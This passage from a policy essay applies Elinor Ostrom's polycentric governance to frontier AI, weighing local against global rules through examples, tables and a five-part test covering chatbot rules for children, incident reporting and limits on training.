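Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. The main developers are few and know one another, but outsiders may learn late, or never, what happens inside the companies, as the Medicare breach showed.

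Ostrom also listed five weaknesses: leakage, inconsistent policies, free riding, poor certification and gaming of the rules. Her examples of the last two come from a UN scheme that let companies earn credits for cutting emissions in developing countries. In most of 93 randomly chosen projects, the consultants hired to check the cuts lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case. Some factories also seem to have produced a harmful gas mainly to earn credits for destroying it. Frontier AI developers could similarly shop for undemanding auditors, or report trivial incidents if regulators rewarded the number of reports.

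She called an international treaty a major and necessary step, and never claimed that local efforts would be enough on their own. She admitted that the existing efforts hadn't yet greatly reduced worldwide emissions, which have risen since she wrote. But she argued that waiting for a treaty before doing anything "maximizes the risk involved for everyone".

### Polycentric governance of AI

Several recent papers apply the idea to AI. Faveri and colleagues think a network of governments, companies and civil society groups may suit AI better than a single point of control. They compare this approach with finance and food safety, where no central authority sets all the rules. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) divides the work by role. Developers would test their models, organisations that use AI would monitor it locally, regulators would set standards and liability rules,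 and the public would criticise and apply democratic pressure.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside people, the state and companies. It proposes a federal system of checks and balances among the four. It assumes liberal democracies with market economies and leaves other political systems to separate study. That is a serious gap for a worldwide scheme, because China is one of the two leading countries in AI.

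These papers rely mainly on theory and comparisons with other fields. They give good reasons to expect that many authorities can govern everyday uses of AI, but they don't show that those authorities could contain a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

### Harms that nobody can reverse

Climate change is slow, and each tonne of emissions adds a little to the harm, so if a city misses its target, other places can make up some of the difference later. But no amount of care elsewhere can make up for one open-weight model that helps people make a deadly pathogen.

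When each of the five regulators has a 40% chance of failing, the system fails only 1% of the time if one working regulator is enough, but 92% of the time if all five must work. Variety therefore makes the system safer when one success is enough and more dangerous when every regulator must succeed. Learning by trial and error also assumes that people survive the errors, and trust takes time to develop. Chesterman similarly worries that the rest of the world may not have time for small groups to build norms gradually.

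Ostrom's defenders can partly answer this objection by noting that a polycentric system can include a treaty for the few harms that need one, and that smaller incidents often come before sudden disasters. The attack on Hugging Face gave developers and governments a warning without causing a catastrophe. Local authorities can learn from such incidents if they hear about them.

Worldwide institutions may not be created in time either. According to Chesterman, major changes in the global order require a crisis, as when two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Chatham House also thinks durable AI governance may come only after a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse than coordination. The Montreal Protocol is an exception because governments acted quickly. Relying on a crisis to prompt action is reasonable when smaller harms come first, but it is a poor plan when the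 first case could leave no chance to recover.

### Substitutes, complements or stages

People who agree on all of this may still disagree about how local and global measures affect each other. The two are **substitutes** if having one makes the other less valuable, **complements** if having one makes the other more valuable, and **stages** if one usually has to come first.

Suppose criminals attempt 100 AI-assisted attacks on hospitals a year and 20 succeed. Better patching would halve the success rate, and worldwide limits on cyber models would halve the number of attempts. Either measure alone would prevent 10 breaches, but together they would prevent 15. Each prevents half as many once the other is in place, so they are partial substitutes.

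Training limits, by contrast, are more effective when treaties and national laws are combined. A treaty has little effect in a country with no law to enforce it, and a national law does little to reduce the worldwide risk if foreign developers continue without limits. *Building trust in AI through a new global governance framework*, an opinion piece by the investor Jake Yu, also treats the two levels as complements. It proposes a global core of common standards for safety and transparency, to which each country would add its own rules for fields such as health, work or defence. It offers no evidence that countries would adopt this design.

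*Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) finds that countries can most easily begin with training for officials, incident reporting and shared terms for risks. These don't require them to reveal sensitive details, and they create the conditions for stronger governance. The three American state laws may have been a similar early stage, since Congress borrowed from them. But the laws also gave companies a reason to seek a federal ceiling, so a local law can lead to a wider rule that blocks further local protection.

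| Framing | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| **Substitutes** | Countries with good defences suffer little from models built elsewhere, or voters who see local progress lose interest in wider rules |
| **Complements** | Treaties work mainly where members have matching laws, and those laws work better once a treaty exists |
| **Stages** | Places that adopt local rules later join wider agreements more often than similar places that don't |

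Researchers would have to be careful with the last comparison, because a country that worries about AI may do both because of that worry. They could instead compare places where a bill narrowly passed with places where a similar bill narrowly failed.

Experiments on climate policy give some evidence for the fear that local action weakens support for wider action. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan. Those randomly asked to report their own energy-saving actions were less likely to support a higher tax on carbon. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, found that offering people a mild measure, enrolling households in green energy by default, reduced their support for a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when people were told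 how little the measure would achieve.

These experiments measured opinions about household energy, so they may not predict how voters or legislators will think about AI. But they do suggest that a government that passes a modest AI law, or a company that announces a safeguard, should take the easy precaution of stating which dangers the measure doesn't address.

### A five-part test

Five questions help to place a problem:

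- **Spillover:** How much of the harm or benefit falls on people outside the place that makes the rule?
- **Aggregation rule:** Do partial efforts add up, or can one participant undo them?
- **Reversibility:** Can people repair the damage and change a bad rule?
- **Time available:** Could a wider agreement take effect before the harm occurs?
- **Differences in values:** Do people disagree about the aim, or only about how to reach it?

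The case for a wide rule is stronger when a problem has large spillovers, depends on the weakest link, or could cause irreversible harm. Strong differences in values are a reason to prefer a local rule. When time is short, there is more reason to do whatever somebody can do now, even if it is incomplete.

| | Children's chatbot rules | Incident reporting | Limits on training the most capable models |
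|---|---|---|---|
| **Spillover** | Mostly small | Large benefits abroad | Very large |
| **Aggregation rule** | Each country mainly protects its own children | Sum, with a threshold for seeing patterns | Mutual restraint |
| **Reversibility** | Governments can change the rules, though some harm to children lasts | High, apart from leaks of sensitive details | Possibly none |
| **Time available** | Countries can act now | Countries can act now | Unknown, and perhaps shorter than a treaty takes |
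| **Differences in values** | Large | Small | Small about avoiding catastrophe, large about its likelihood and who should lead |
| **Best level** | National or local | National laws with a common format | Every country and company able to train such models |

**Children's chatbot rules** belong mainly at the national level or below. Suppose one country bans companion chatbots for children under 16, while another leaves the decision to parents. If 10 of every 100 children in the first country get around the ban by using a foreign service, a worldwide ban could protect those 10, but it would also take the decision away from parents in the second country. The first country could protect many of the 10 itself by requiring foreign services to check its residents' ages. The two countries could still share a technical standard for proving age without revealing identity, since that wouldn't require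 either to set a particular age limit.

**Incident reporting** should start locally, with countries pooling their reports soon after. Suppose a pattern of failures becomes visible only after 15 reports, and ten countries receive two each. No country could see the pattern alone, but their 20 combined reports would reveal it. Each country can keep its own deadline and penalties if all use the same definition of an incident and the same basic form. A report that describes an unfixed security flaw should go first to the people who can fix it, because wider sharing would also help attackers.

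**Limits on training** belong at the widest level. Chesterman holds a similar view. He thinks the main thing missing globally is a set of red lines for AI that people can't control or contain, and that existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety problems.

The test doesn't make such an agreement possible. Chatham House reports that the US has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, and that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. An agreement that checked only the location and use of large chip clusters would avoid part of China's objection. A narrow mandate and an expiry date would limit the danger of creating a permanent worldwide authority.

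Until the US and China agree on a treaty, each can register its own large clusters, place evaluators inside its own companies and decide in advance what would trigger a pause. These measures would let each government act faster at home after a warning and make a treaty quicker to put into effect, but they wouldn't stop a foreign developer.
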